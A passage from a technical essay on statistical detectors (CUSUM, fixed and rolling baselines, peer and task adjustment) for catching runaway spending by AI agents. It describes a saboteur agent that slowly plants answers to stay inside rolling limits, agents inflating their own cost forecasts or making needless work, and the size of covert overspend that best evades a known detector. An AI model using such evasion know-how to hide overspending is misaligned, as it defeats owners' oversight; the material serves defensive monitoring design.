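Without the condition, false alarms can be far more frequent than the threshold implies, as Ettifouri and colleagues' monitor shows. It computes similar multipliers from overlapping stretches of a model's reasoning, but they do not call it an e-detector because they could not prove the condition. For one set of mathematics problems, they set the threshold by trial at 11.4 on a logarithmic scale. If the condition held, false alarms would be at least 92,000 readings apart on average. Yet 3 of 62 healthy runs set off the alarm, or roughly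 one false alarm in 3,000 readings if those runs were of typical length. For a harder set of problems, they had to raise the threshold to 47.7. That would put false alarms more than 10²⁰ readings apart on average if the condition held, but 14 of 299 healthy runs still triggered the alarm.

*Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2024) describes a detector that can handle dependent readings. It uses confidence sequences, which are ranges for the mean that narrow as data accumulate and that, with probability 1 − α, contain the true value at every moment. The detector keeps starting new sequences and raises the alarm when no single value lies inside all of them, a sign that the mean has changed. The average time to false alarm is at least 1/α readings. To use it on an agent's spending, the owner needs a confidence sequence that remains valid when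 one expensive hour makes the next more likely. Such a sequence will usually be wider, so the detector will take longer to reveal a change.

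## Choosing the baseline

Every detector described so far compares an agent's resource use with a mean and a standard deviation, and most of the calculations have treated both as known. In practice, the owner has to choose which past readings to estimate them from. A fixed baseline goes out of date as the agent's work changes, but one that is updated with new readings can gradually adjust to a runaway until the detector treats it as normal.

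### Fixed baselines

To set a fixed baseline, the owner collects readings while the agent is behaving normally, calculates their mean and standard deviation, and does not update them afterward. The mean of n independent readings typically differs from the true mean by σ/√n. With 16 readings, the typical error is 0.25 standard deviations, or 25 cents for the $4 agent.

If the estimate is 25 cents too low, ordinary spending looks as if it has risen by a quarter of a standard deviation. For a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, SAS gives an average of 142 hourly readings before an alarm, so the owner gets a false alarm every six days instead of the expected 39. If the estimate is 25 cents too high, Siegmund's formula gives about 9,200 hours between false alarms, or more than a year, but the mean delay in catching a $1 overspend rises from about 10 hours to 17. With 16 readings, about one owner in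 three will have an estimate that is off by more than 25 cents.

The table, calculated with Siegmund's formula, shows how the problem shrinks with more data. The target is 938 readings between false alarms, and the last two columns show the actual number if the estimated mean is off by the typical error.

| Baseline readings | Typical error (standard deviations) | False alarm if the mean is too low | False alarm if the mean is too high |
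|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 142 | 9,200 |
| 28 (four weeks, daily) | 0.19 | 214 | 5,200 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 415 | 2,300 |
| 336 (two weeks, hourly) | 0.055 | 596 | 1,500 |
| 672 (four weeks, hourly) | 0.039 | 679 | 1,300 |

AWS advises customers to collect two to four weeks of data before setting thresholds, and warns that detectors with too little history produce false positives that undermine confidence in them. This is sensible for hourly readings, but two weeks of daily bills gives only 14 readings, which is worse than the first row. If successive hours have a correlation of 0.7, two weeks of hourly data (336 readings) determine the mean no better than 59 independent readings would. If the baseline has a separate mean for each hour of the week, four weeks of data provide only four readings for each mean.

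The standard deviation estimated from 16 readings is also typically off by about 18 per cent. That error by itself changes the average time to false alarm to about 200 readings if the estimate is too low, or about 6,000 if it is too high. *Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data*, a 2017 article on detectors that avoid such estimates, cites an example from a textbook by Hawkins and Olwell in which estimating the variance made the true average differ from the intended one by two orders of magnitude.

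An average over many owners hides this. If half of them get a false alarm every 142 readings and half every 9,200, the average is about 4,700, five times the target, yet half the owners get a false alarm every week. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) notes that, for control charts in general, estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even when the average run length increases. *Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) found this pattern in a moving-average chart for variance. With fewer than 50 baseline samples, a few extremely long runs stretched the distribution of run lengths.

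Statisticians differ on how much baseline data is enough. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) recommends at least 100 samples, although with 25 its chart averaged between 24 and 31 samples before a false alarm, against a target of 30. Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, say many hundreds of readings are needed. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, found that estimation error had a substantial effect even with 1,000. Much of the disagreement comes from their different targets for the time to a false alarm. Both that time and the effect of a given error in the estimated mean grow exponentially with the threshold, so a baseline that is adequate for a target of 30 can be far too small for a target of 938. For Gandy and Kvaløy's target of 100,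 the typical error with 1,000 readings would change the actual time to about 86 or 116, a difference few owners would notice.

The proposed remedy is to raise the threshold by an amount that depends on the data. The program draws a new sample of the same size from the baseline readings, with replacement, and estimates a mean and standard deviation from it. It calculates the threshold an owner with those estimates would choose, and the threshold they would need if the original readings described normal use exactly. After many repetitions, it takes the shortfall that only one sample in ten exceeds and adds it to the owner's threshold. In about 90 per cent of applications, false alarms will then be at least as rare as intended.

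Gandy and Kvaløy describe the slowdown in detection as modest, but that depends on having plenty of baseline data. With 336 baseline readings, allowing only for error in the estimated mean would raise the $4 agent's threshold from 5 to about 5.7, and the mean delay in detecting a $1 overspend from 10.3 hours to about 11.6. With 16 readings, the threshold would have to be about 10.5 and the delay would be about 21 hours.

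More data cannot help if the readings include a runaway. Suppose the agent that normally spends $4 an hour was stuck in a loop for a tenth of the baseline period and spent $14 an hour during it. The estimated mean is then $5 and the standard deviation $3.16. The 3σ limit rises to about $14.50, so if the loop returns, fewer than a third of its hours will exceed the limit. A lasting rise to $5 an hour would look normal because it matches the estimated mean. The owner should look for outlying readings before calculating anything, or use the median, which barely changes when a tenth of the readings are outliers.

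Even a perfect baseline goes out of date when normal spending changes. If business growth legitimately raises the agent's costs by 8 cents an hour each week, spending is half a standard deviation above the baseline after about six weeks, and the CUSUM raises a false alarm every 38 hours. After 12 weeks it does so roughly twice a day. A fall in costs can hide a runaway. If a price cut brings normal spending down to $3, a runaway that adds $1 only returns it to the $4 baseline, and the detector raises no alarm. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, ran a second CUSUM for decreases partly for this reason. An alarm from the second CUSUM is a signal to re-estimate the baseline.

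### Self-starting baselines

The owner of a new agent may not want to wait two weeks before monitoring it. In 1987 Douglas Hawkins proposed a CUSUM that needs as few as three readings to start and keeps improving its baseline as it runs. Lombard and Hawkins set out the procedure. The program standardises each reading X_n with the mean and standard deviation of all the earlier ones:

W_n = (X_n − mean of the first n − 1) / (standard deviation of the first n − 1)

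Because both estimates are rough at first, W_n is more variable than a true standardised reading. The program corrects for this with

U_n = Φ⁻¹( F_(n−2)( W_n √((n − 1)/n) ) )

F_(n−2) gives the probability of a value this low or lower when the standard deviation is estimated. It uses Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, which resembles a bell curve but has heavier tails. Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into the standardised value with the same probability under a bell curve. The CUSUM then adds up U_n − k as usual. If the costs are independent and normally distributed, the U values are too, so the usual thresholds give exactly the usual false alarm rate.

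The agent that sorts customer letters spent an average of 20 cents a minute over its first ten minutes, with a standard deviation of 2 cents. A fault then began, and it spent 25, 24 and 27 cents in the next three minutes. With a fixed baseline, these readings are 2.5, 2 and 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, and a CUSUM with k = 0.5 that starts from zero in minute 11 reaches 6.5, above the threshold of 5. With the self-starting baseline, they become 2.04, 1.31 and 2.09, and the sum reaches only 3.9. Part of the difference is justified, since ten readings are too few to treat the estimated mean and standard deviation as exact, as the fixed baseline does. The rest comes from contamination, because by minute 13 the faulty readings of 25 and 24 cents have entered the self-starting baseline and raised its standard deviation to 2.5 cents.

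A self-starting baseline is therefore weakest against a runaway that begins early. If the change comes after ten readings, ten more bring half of the increase into the baseline mean, whereas a change after 1,000 readings takes another 1,000 to have the same effect. With that many readings, each new one hardly moves the baseline, so it goes out of date much as a fixed one does.

Keefe, Woodall and Jones-Farmer argued in 2015 that the method does not remove estimation error, because owners with different early readings will get different false-alarm rates. Lombard and Hawkins replied that this is true only if an owner reuses the same early readings after every alarm. Hawkins's procedure requires new readings each time, so the average false-alarm rate over many restarts is correct. Their reply is mathematically sound, but an owner with one agent may restart the procedure only a few times a year,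 and unlucky early readings can still distort the false-alarm rate for several weeks. The guarantee also holds only for normally distributed data. If costs are skewed, the owner can take logarithms first or, as Lombard and Hawkins suggest, use a CUSUM of each reading's rank among those so far, which needs no baseline estimates.

The program can reduce contamination by restricting which readings enter the baseline. *On Monitoring High-Dimensional Processes with Individual Observations* (2021) proposes adding a reading only if the chart has classified it as normal. This keeps out large spikes, but an overspend of 1.9 standard deviations passes a 3σ check every time. Capizzi and Masarotto (2020), in *Guaranteed in-control control chart performance with cautious parameter learning*, delay the updates instead. They report less variation in false-alarm rates and much better detection than with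 widened limits. A delay gives the detector time to react before suspect readings enter the baseline, but it does not help with a change that the detector would never have caught. Zago and Capizzi, in *Cautious learning*, describe fixed and continually updated baselines as opposite ends of a trade-off between bias and variance. The fixed estimate is noisy because it rests on limited data, while the updated one may be biased because it can include abnormal readings.

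### Rolling baselines

A rolling baseline drops old readings as it adds new ones, so it can follow an agent whose work keeps changing. The owner chooses a window, such as the last 168 hours, and the program recalculates the mean and standard deviation after every reading. AWS's *Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends this approach because a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous". It suggests weekly windows for agents that their developers are still changing, and monthly or longer ones for stable agents.

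The window limits how long a runaway stays visible. If spending jumps by δ standard deviations, then after r readings the baseline mean has absorbed about r/w of the jump, where w is the length of the window, and the average standardised reading has fallen to δ(1 − r/w). The CUSUM climbs only while that exceeds k. Leaving chance aside, its total climb is about

w(δ − k)² / (2δ)

If the sum peaks below the threshold h, it falls again without raising an alarm. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a four-week window of hourly readings can catch jumps larger than about 0.6 standard deviations. The minimum is about 0.7 for a one-week window and 1.2 for a one-day window. With a one-day window, an owner would probably miss a steady overspend of $1 an hour by the $4 agent, or about $8,700 a year. A short window also increases estimation error. With a 14-reading window, a 3σ limit produces a false alarm about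 once in 160 readings instead of once in 741.

Gradual increases are even harder to detect. Suppose an agent's growing memory files raise its hourly cost by 10 cents each week. A one-week baseline trails the current level by about half a week, so a typical reading is only 5 cents above the baseline mean, however long the growth has lasted. After a year the agent spends $9.20 an hour instead of $4, and the total excess is about $22,700. A fixed baseline eventually catches drift this slow, but a rolling one may never do so. AWS says its automatically updated baselines catch drift that static thresholds miss, which can be true when the drift is fast compared with the window.

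### Fixed and rolling limits on simulated agents

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compares the two baselines on a group of agents and proves how a rolling baseline fails. The experiments monitored the agents' answers to questions rather than their spending, so they are evidence about spending only by analogy, but the mathematics of the baseline is the same in both cases.

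Their main simulation has five agents built on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The answers to 50 questions are divided among the agents at the start. Forty of the answers never change, while the other ten change from time to time, like the answer to a question about the weather. At every step, each agent asks another agent five questions and stores what it learns. Agents that never overwrote an old answer fell to about 20 per cent accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance. Agents that preferred recent answers did much better, but their behaviour never settled down, so change was normal for them, as it is for an agent whose workload varies.

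To monitor the group, Helm and colleagues turned all the agents' answers at each step into vectors, measured how much the answers differed between agents and between steps, and compressed the result into one number per step. Steps at which the group behaved similarly have similar numbers. They applied Shewhart limits to that number. The healthy group soon drifted out of the limits and set off repeated false alarms when the baseline was fixed at steps 100 to 300, but it stayed mostly within them when the baseline was a rolling window of 200 steps.

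The researchers then made one agent a saboteur. From step 400 it answered some questions with a planted phrase, and the share of such answers rose to 75 per cent. When the rise took ten steps, the monitored number jumped outside the rolling limits. When the rise took 800 steps, the limits moved with the number, which mostly stayed inside them. The slow attack also did more lasting harm. The other agents' accuracy dropped sharply after the fast attack but partly recovered, whereas under the slow one it declined to a lower level and stayed there.

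To measure how often this happens, Helm and colleagues ran 100 replications of each of three conditions: no saboteur, a rise over 100 steps and a rise over 800 steps. They used limits of 2, 3 and 5 standard deviations. The fast attack produced clear spikes in the alarm rate at all three limits. The slow one produced fewer alarms at every limit, and at 5 standard deviations its alarm rate was nearly the same as with no saboteur. Calling a language model for several hundred simulations would have cost too much, so they replaced it with a simple program that looked up stored answers and repeated the planted phrase 80 per cent of the time. In a direct comparison, the program's results resembled those of the real model.

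Results from larger simulations with a similar program were more mixed. In one with 100,000 agents, 100 saboteurs planted their phrase in the memories of 57 per cent of the other agents, and alarms were no more frequent than in matched runs without saboteurs. But several of the comparisons in that set rest on four alarms or fewer. With a smaller stock of questions, a single saboteur reached all the other agents, and in groups of 1,000 or more the alarm rate rose by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. An owner without a clean group for comparison would have had difficulty recognising that increase.

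Suppose the readings are independent and follow one distribution, and from some moment on they are all shifted by the same amount. Once a rolling baseline's window contains only readings from after the shift, the probability of an alarm returns exactly to the ordinary false-alarm rate. This is because adding the same amount to the current reading and to every reading in the window raises the mean by that amount and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the standardised reading stays the same. If the readings are logarithms of an agent's costs, doubling the costs adds log 2 to each reading, and after one window alarms are no more likely than they were before the doubling.

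The theorem extends this to an adversary who changes the group's behaviour gradually. It states that for any target below a certain ceiling, and with enough saboteurs, some pattern of behaviour reaches the target in finite time with high probability, while the chance of an alarm at each step stays as close as desired to the ordinary false-alarm rate. Helm and colleagues assume that

- normal readings are independent, share one continuous distribution and have few extreme values;
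- the group's displacement is proportional to the expected number of planted answers, up to a limit;
- the displacement becomes more predictable as the number of saboteurs grows;
- the effect on the monitored number at each step shrinks as planted answers become rarer.

They acknowledge that independence does not hold even in their own simulations, but expect the result to hold under weaker conditions. They did not derive the last three assumptions from the behaviour of real agents. Even if the theorem holds, the alarm rate during an attack is close to the false-alarm rate, which is not zero. Some alarms will therefore occur by chance during a long attack, and an owner who investigates each one thoroughly may find the cause.

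Helm and colleagues explain why a CUSUM does not solve the problem, even though it adds up deviations that a Shewhart chart would discard. The CUSUM sums differences from the baseline, so if the baseline has moved, there is little left to add. After a sudden shift, the sum keeps only what it gathered while the shift was entering the window. During a slow shift, each difference can stay below the allowance, in which case the sum never builds up. They still expect that running a CUSUM beside a Shewhart chart would leave fewer ways to evade both. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline still measures against the old level, but it also accumulates every legitimate change.

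From these results Helm and colleagues conclude that rolling limits tolerate learning but miss slow adversaries, while fixed limits catch slow adversaries but don't tolerate learning. They conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate change and catch every adversary, but they have proved this only for rolling baselines. It is also a conjecture that, for any particular slow attack, someone could design a detector that catches it.

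### Anchors, approvals and limits on movement

An owner can keep a rolling baseline to detect sudden jumps and run a second CUSUM against a fixed baseline, the anchor. For the agent whose memory files add 10 cents an hour each week, a CUSUM with k = 0.5, h = 5 and a fixed mean of $4 would almost certainly raise an alarm within the first month. It would also do so if the same increase came from new customers, so the anchor brings back the alarms about legitimate growth that the rolling baseline was meant to prevent. But the anchor check can be less sensitive, because the rolling baseline handles sudden changes. If it raises an alarm only when a week's average is 25 per cent above the anchor, an agent whose costs legitimately double over a year will cause about three alarms.

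Moving the anchor requires a decision about whether the new level is acceptable. If only a person can move it, someone has to review a slow increase every time it adds another 25 per cent. The request for approval should show the total change since the agent was first deployed, because any 25 per cent increase can look reasonable by itself. The reviewer also needs evidence that does not come from the agent, which could supply a plausible reason for every increase. In surgery, Steiner and colleagues wanted an independent assessor with clinical knowledge to examine the cases behind an alarm. After approval, the new baseline needs new readings. Until there are enough of them, the old anchor with a higher limit can provide some protection.

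A limit on how far the baseline can move needs no human involvement, at least until spending reaches it. If the baseline mean of the $4-an-hour agent can rise by at most 1 per cent a week, the baseline cannot absorb a runaway after one window, as the lemma would otherwise allow. But the increases compound, so after a year the mean could be 68 per cent higher, at $6.71, and the agent could have spent about $10,800 more than at the old rate without ever exceeding the baseline. A limit measured from the anchor is safer. If the mean can never be more than 25 per cent above $4 without approval, the baseline can hide at most $1 an hour of extra spending. A weekly limit also causes problems after a holiday, because the mean has fallen and may not rise as fast as the workload.

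These measures limit the damage and determine when a person has to check, but they can't distinguish a wanted increase from an unwanted one. For that, the owner needs information about something other than the agent's past resource use.

### Peer groups

The baseline can come from other agents that do the same work. Each hour, the program subtracts these peers' average spending from the agent's and monitors the difference. A price change, a busy Monday or a new model version affects all the agents, so its effect cancels out. For a new agent, the program can also use the peers' history instead of waiting for the agent to build up its own.

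Subtracting the average cost of an agent's peers helps more when the agents share more of their variation. Suppose half of the variance in an agent's hourly costs comes from customer demand that affects every agent equally. Subtracting the average of four peers removes that half but adds a little noise from the peers, so a $1 overspend that was 1 standard deviation becomes about 1.26 standard deviations. If the agents share no variation, the subtraction only adds noise, and the same overspend becomes 0.89 standard deviations.

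The peers have to be similar to the agent being monitored. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same programming tasks. The ranking of the models stayed much the same on the 230 tasks that all of them solved and the 100 that all of them failed, which suggests that the difference came more from the models than from the tasks. An agent that has just switched to a model that uses more tokens would therefore look like a runaway next to peers that have not switched. Subtracting the peers' usage also hides any fault that affects the whole group at once, such as a bad update.

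A baseline taken from peers can mislead when the peers do different work. At the British hospital that Steiner and colleagues studied, trainee heart surgeons had the easy cases, and a senior surgeon took over any operation that ran into serious difficulty. The trainees lost 2.5 per cent of their patients, compared with 6.6 per cent for the hospital as a whole. An ordinary CUSUM signalled that the trainees were better than their colleagues, and another signalled that an experienced surgeon was worse. Both signals disappeared after adjustment for the patients' condition.

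### Adjusting for the task

The adjustment gives every patient a separate baseline. Steiner and colleagues had records of 6,994 operations from 1992 to 1998. They used the 2,218 from the first two years to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 30 days from the Parsonnet score, which combines age, diabetes, kidney function and other factors known before surgery. The estimates ranged from 2.5 to 86 per cent. To detect a doubling of the odds of death, a patient with risk p adds one of two scores to the CUSUM:

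log( 2 / (1 + p) ) if the patient dies, and log( 1 / (1 + p) ) if the patient survives

The scores are log-likelihood ratios, as in the ordinary CUSUM. The death of a patient with a 2.5 per cent risk adds 0.67, and survival subtracts 0.02. For a patient with a risk of about 54 per cent, death adds 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43. With a threshold of 4.5, the chart averages 9,600 patients before a false alarm, about nine years at this hospital, and takes 215 patients to detect a doubling of the odds.

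For an agent, the expected cost m of a task can take the place of the expected risk. Suppose the logarithm of actual cost divided by expected cost normally varies around zero with standard deviation s, and the owner wants to detect a runaway that multiplies costs by R. A task that costs x then scores

(log R / s²) × ( log(x/m) − ½ log R )

Smékal's repeated runs of identical tasks imply an s of about 0.29. With R = 1.5, a task that costs what the owner expected scores −0.96, and one that costs twice as much scores about 2.3, whether the expected cost was $2 or $200. A change from easy to hard tasks no longer sets off the alarm, because m rises with x.

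A simpler version adds up actual minus expected cost in dollars. Surgeons have a similar chart of actual minus expected deaths, which Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, recommend as easy to understand. But it detects changes more slowly. Steiner and colleagues calculated that, with the same rate of false alarms, it took 485 patients to detect the change that the likelihood scores detected in 215. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, advise hospitals that like such a display to keep it and run the likelihood version in the background. This arrangement also suits an agent's owner, because the dollar total shows how much the agent has overspent so far. The method also works for outcomes that aren't yes-or-no. *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons* describes CUSUMs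 of operating time, which accumulates like an agent's costs, with an adjustment for the mix of cases.

The baseline then depends on how well someone can predict a task's token use. Human judgement is a weak guide. On the tasks that Bai and colleagues studied, 6.7 per cent of those that experts expected to take a programmer less than 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task of over an hour. The agents' own forecasts had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were systematically too low. Ouyang and colleagues' forecasting program did somewhat better on some tasks. The forecasts it made before a task started had an average error of about 4 per cent of average use for questions about long documents, where the document's length largely determines use, and 16 per cent for a set of knowledge questions. But its prediction intervals contained 82 per cent of outcomes instead of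 the intended 90 per cent, so limits based on them would produce too many false alarms.

A forecast that is always 20 per cent too low does no harm if the owner corrects for it using past tasks. Random forecast errors slow detection. If they are as large as the variation between repeated runs, they double the variance of log(x/m), which halves the evidence from each task and roughly doubles the delay.

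The agent must also be unable to influence the forecast. The Parsonnet score omits the technical difficulty of a patient's coronary arteries. Steiner and colleagues support this omission because a surgeon who assessed the difficulty could exaggerate the risk, knowingly or not, and always appear to do better than expected. An agent that estimates the resources its own tasks will need could exaggerate in the same way. It is safer to base the forecast on quantities that can be measured before the agent starts, such as the length of a customer's letter or the number of files in a program.

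The updating problem also arises here. Poloniecki, Valencia and Littlejohns (1998), in *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate*, adjusted each patient's expected survival for the hospital's recent performance. Steiner and colleagues objected that such updating can hide small, gradual changes, and a quarter of a century later Helm and colleagues proved a version of the same point for agents. An owner who continually re-estimates expected costs from an agent's latest tasks is also using a rolling baseline. The owner can avoid this by keeping the formula fixed and changing only the facts about each task that go into it, although a new model or price list will still require a new formula.

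Task adjustment can miss two kinds of runaway use. First, an agent stuck in a loop never completes its task, so the task never appears on a chart that scores only completed tasks. The program should also score unfinished tasks once their cost exceeds the expected total. Second, an agent that gives itself unnecessary work may have a normal cost for every task. To catch this, the owner has to compare total spending with a count of work that the agent cannot influence, such as the number of letters customers sent that day.

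## Slow increases that stay under the threshold

Even an owner who knows an agent's normal spending exactly can miss some overspending for a long time, because a CUSUM tends not to climb when the excess is smaller than its allowance. Many such increases are innocent, as when developers add instructions to a prompt or an agent's memory files grow, and each call costs slightly more. But an agent or a thief who knew the detector's settings could choose the size of overspend that costs the most before an alarm. No known incident involved such a choice, but this worst case is still worth calculating because an innocent increase of any constant size cannot cost more than it on average.

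### Gradual ramps

Statisticians usually model gradual growth as a ramp, in which the mean rises by the same amount with every reading. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (Aerne, Champ and Rigdon, 1991) compares how quickly several control charts detect a ramp. Knoth reproduces its results for moving averages in *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift*, part of an R package's documentation. The charts average 465 readings between false alarms. If the mean rises by 0.0056 standard deviations per reading, a moving average with a weight of 0.133 takes 77 readings to raise an alarm, while a Shewhart limit takes 137, according to Knoth. Adding runs rules, which also raise an alarm when, for example, four of the last five readings are moderately high, reduces the Shewhart delay to 105 readings at best.

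For the agent that normally spends $4 an hour with a standard deviation of $1, this ramp raises the hourly cost by about half a cent every hour. When the moving average raises an alarm, the agent is spending 43 cents an hour too much and has wasted at least $17. With the Shewhart limit, the figures are 77 cents and $53. These losses are minimums because they are calculated from the mean delay, and under a ramp, a delay ten hours longer than the mean adds more to the loss than a delay ten hours shorter subtracts.

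Slow ramps favour detectors that average over many readings. *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes subject to drifts* (Zou, Liu and Wang, 2009) studied moving averages that gave a false alarm about once every 1,730 readings. When the mean rose by 0.0005 standard deviations per reading, a moving average that put a weight of 0.035 on the newest reading detected the rise after 317 readings, while one with a weight of 0.23 took 440. When the mean rose by 0.1 standard deviations per reading, the larger weight was slightly faster, taking 13.8 readings compared with 15.5.

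The CUSUM and the moving average perform similarly on most ramps. R Documentation's *xDcusum.arl* lists results that F. F. Gan published in 1992 for a CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 8. The table compares them with results for two of Aerne and colleagues' moving averages, with the ramps converted into dollars for the $4 agent.

| Rise in hourly cost, per hour | Moving average, weight 0.133 | Moving average, weight 0.5 | CUSUM |
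|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 465 | 737 |
| 1 cent | 54.2 | 71.2 | 52.0 |
| 10 cents | 13.1 | 14.6 | 15.0 |
| $1 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The comparison is approximate because the moving averages signal falls as well as rises. A false alarm about a rise therefore comes roughly every 930 readings.

Gan's figures cover ramps from a hundredth of a cent per hour to $3 per hour. Over that range, the mean delay falls from 475 hours to 3.3. The loss before the alarm, calculated from the mean delays, varies much less, staying between $11 and about $22, because steeper ramps cost more each hour but are detected sooner.

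If an agent's memory files raise its hourly cost by 10 cents every week, this CUSUM, which uses a fixed baseline, would detect the increase after about ten days, when the agent was spending about 14 cents an hour too much. An increase that levels off below the allowance can go undetected for much longer.

### A constant excess below the allowance

Suppose the $4 agent starts to spend a constant 15 cents an hour more than it needs. With k = 0.5, the CUSUM drifts downwards by 0.35 per reading on average, so it reaches the threshold only after a chance run of expensive hours. The table shows the mean delay and the undetected excess, calculated with Siegmund's formula, for the textbook threshold of 5 and for 7.35, the threshold that minimised the agent's total costs when runaways wasted $1 an hour.

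| Overspend per hour | Delay, h = 5 (hours) | Undetected excess, h = 5 | Delay, h = 7.35 (hours) | Undetected excess, h = 7.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 619 | $31 | 5,240 | $262 |
| $0.15 | 284 | $43 | 1,556 | $233 |
| $0.25 | 142 | $35 | 523 | $131 |
| $0.50 | 38 | $19 | 73 | $36 |
| $1.00 | 10 | $10 | 15 | $15 |

With the threshold at 5, the loss peaks at about $43, when the agent overspends by 13 to 15 cents an hour. Smaller overspends cost less in total because they waste less each hour, and larger ones because they trigger an alarm sooner. The peak is about 43 times the standard deviation of hourly spending, so for the agent that spends $400 an hour with a standard deviation of $100, the same settings allow a loss of $4,300 over about two weeks.

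Published run lengths show the same pattern. The *xcusum.ad* page in the documentation for the R package spc reproduces 1986 results for a CUSUM that detects changes in both directions, with k = 0.5 and h = 4. This CUSUM averages 163 readings between false alarms and takes 71.6 to detect a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, so it raises an alarm only a little more than twice as fast with the shift as without it.

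Raising the threshold delays detection much more when the overspend is below the allowance than when it is above. For an overspend of $1 an hour, each extra unit of threshold adds two hours to the delay. For 15 cents an hour, each extra unit roughly doubles the delay, because reaching the higher threshold takes a less likely run of expensive hours. When the overspend exactly equals the allowance of 50 cents, the sum rises and falls without a trend, and the delay grows with the square of the threshold.

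Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, prove a general version of this pattern for CUSUM-type counters whose scores are bounded. Let A be the average time to false alarm. The detection delay grows in proportion to log A if the counter climbs after the change, as (log A)² if it has no trend, and as a power of A if it still tends downwards. Standardised costs that follow a bell curve are unbounded, but Siegmund's formula gives the same three cases for them. In the third case, a shift of δ gives a power of 1 − δ/k, so for an overspend of half the allowance, the delay grows roughly as the square root of A.

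Zhou and colleagues studied agents that store answers for reuse and stop trusting a stored answer when it fails too often. Some systems give successes and failures equal weight. If a stored answer's failure rate rises from 5 to 25 per cent, it still succeeds more often than it fails, so the evidence against it drifts downwards. In their calculations, a counter that gave a failure seven times the weight of a success detected this change in 41 uses, 5.7 times faster than an equal-weight counter with a similar rate of false alarms. In a test with 156 stored answers that had gone stale, counters modelled on two existing agent-memory systems left about half in use at the end, while a rule that weighted successes and failures by their likelihood ratios left 2 per cent.

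### An adversary who knows the detector

A higher threshold thus gives an adversary more room, and the adversary can take advantage of it by choosing a smaller overspend. Ramtin and colleagues calculated how much harm this can do when the detector observes a signal continuously. Before the change, the signal varies randomly around zero. Afterwards it has an upward drift of μ standard deviations per unit of time. The mean time to a false alarm and the mean detection delay are exactly

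E_∞[T] = (2/μ²)(e^h − h − 1)

E_0[T] = (2/μ²)(e^(−h) + h − 1)

The threshold h applies here to the sum of log-likelihood ratios. To find the delay at a given false-alarm rate, the owner sets E_∞[T] in the first formula to the required average γ, solves for h, and puts that h into the second formula.

How the detection delay grows with γ depends on μ√γ. If the adversary keeps μ fixed while γ grows, the delay increases only logarithmically, as in Lorden's law. If the adversary reduces μ in proportion to 1/√γ, the delay becomes a fixed fraction of γ, about 56 per cent when μ is exactly 1/√γ. If μ shrinks faster still, the delay approaches γ, so the alarm comes hardly any sooner than a false alarm would have come without an attack. Ramtin and colleagues call the adversary covert in the last two cases.

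The square root arises because the standard deviation of a total of γ independent readings is √γ times that of one reading. Over 938 hours, the $4 agent's total spending typically varies by about $31 from chance alone. An excess much smaller than that is hard to distinguish from chance before a false alarm occurs.

Harm is the drift multiplied by the delay, and Ramtin and colleagues show that it grows as √γ under the adversary's best choice. Very small drifts go undetected for longer but do less total damage. Maximising the product of their formulas over μ puts the most harmful drift at about 3.3/√γ, with a delay of 0.23γ and an average loss of 0.77√γ standard deviations. For the $4 agent with γ = 938, this is an extra 11 cents an hour for 216 hours, an average loss of $24.

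These figures assume the optimal detector in Lorden's problem, a CUSUM designed for the adversary's exact drift, so no defender can do better. A CUSUM with an allowance chosen for larger shifts permits bigger losses. The table compares the two.

| Average time to false alarm | Largest average loss, CUSUM with k = 0.5 | Limit for any detector |
|---|---|---|
| 938 hours (39 days) | $43 | $24 |
| 9,970 hours (14 months) | $290 | $77 |
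| 141,000 hours (16 years) | $2,900 | $290 |

With the allowance fixed at 0.5, the largest possible loss grows almost in proportion to the time between false alarms. Raising the threshold from 5 to 10 stops nearly all false alarms and adds little to the loss from a runaway that wastes $1 an hour, but the most an owner could lose to a smaller overspend rises from $43 to $2,900. Losing $2,900 would take an overspend of about 5.5 cents an hour lasting nearly six years.

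Even so, the possible loss grows more slowly than the time between false alarms. Divided by that time, the three losses in the middle column are 4.6, 2.9 and 2.0 cents an hour. The loss stops at the alarm if the owner finds the cause, but an owner who looks briefly, finds nothing and resets the sum to zero will lose another $43 on average before the next alarm.

Ramtin and colleagues later studied readings that come one at a time, as an agent's do, so that the sum can overshoot the threshold. They proved that, under certain conditions, this overshoot becomes negligible as the adversary's distribution approaches that of ordinary readings, and they verified the conditions for Gaussian and exponential readings. The adversary is then covert if γ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence stays finite, which means that the readings in a typical false-alarm period together contain only limited evidence.

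The condition also covers an adversary who changes both the mean and the spread of the readings. If harm grows as the divergence to the power ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1, the worst total harm grows as γ^(1−ρ). For a small rise in average spending, the divergence is proportional to the square of the rise, so ρ is 1/2 and the worst total harm again grows as the square root of γ.

Ramtin and colleagues' adversary chooses one level of overspending and keeps to it. An agent that could measure its own spending and adjust it each hour might overspend more without being detected, so the average losses in the table may not be the maximum.

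### Measuring detectors by the harm they allow

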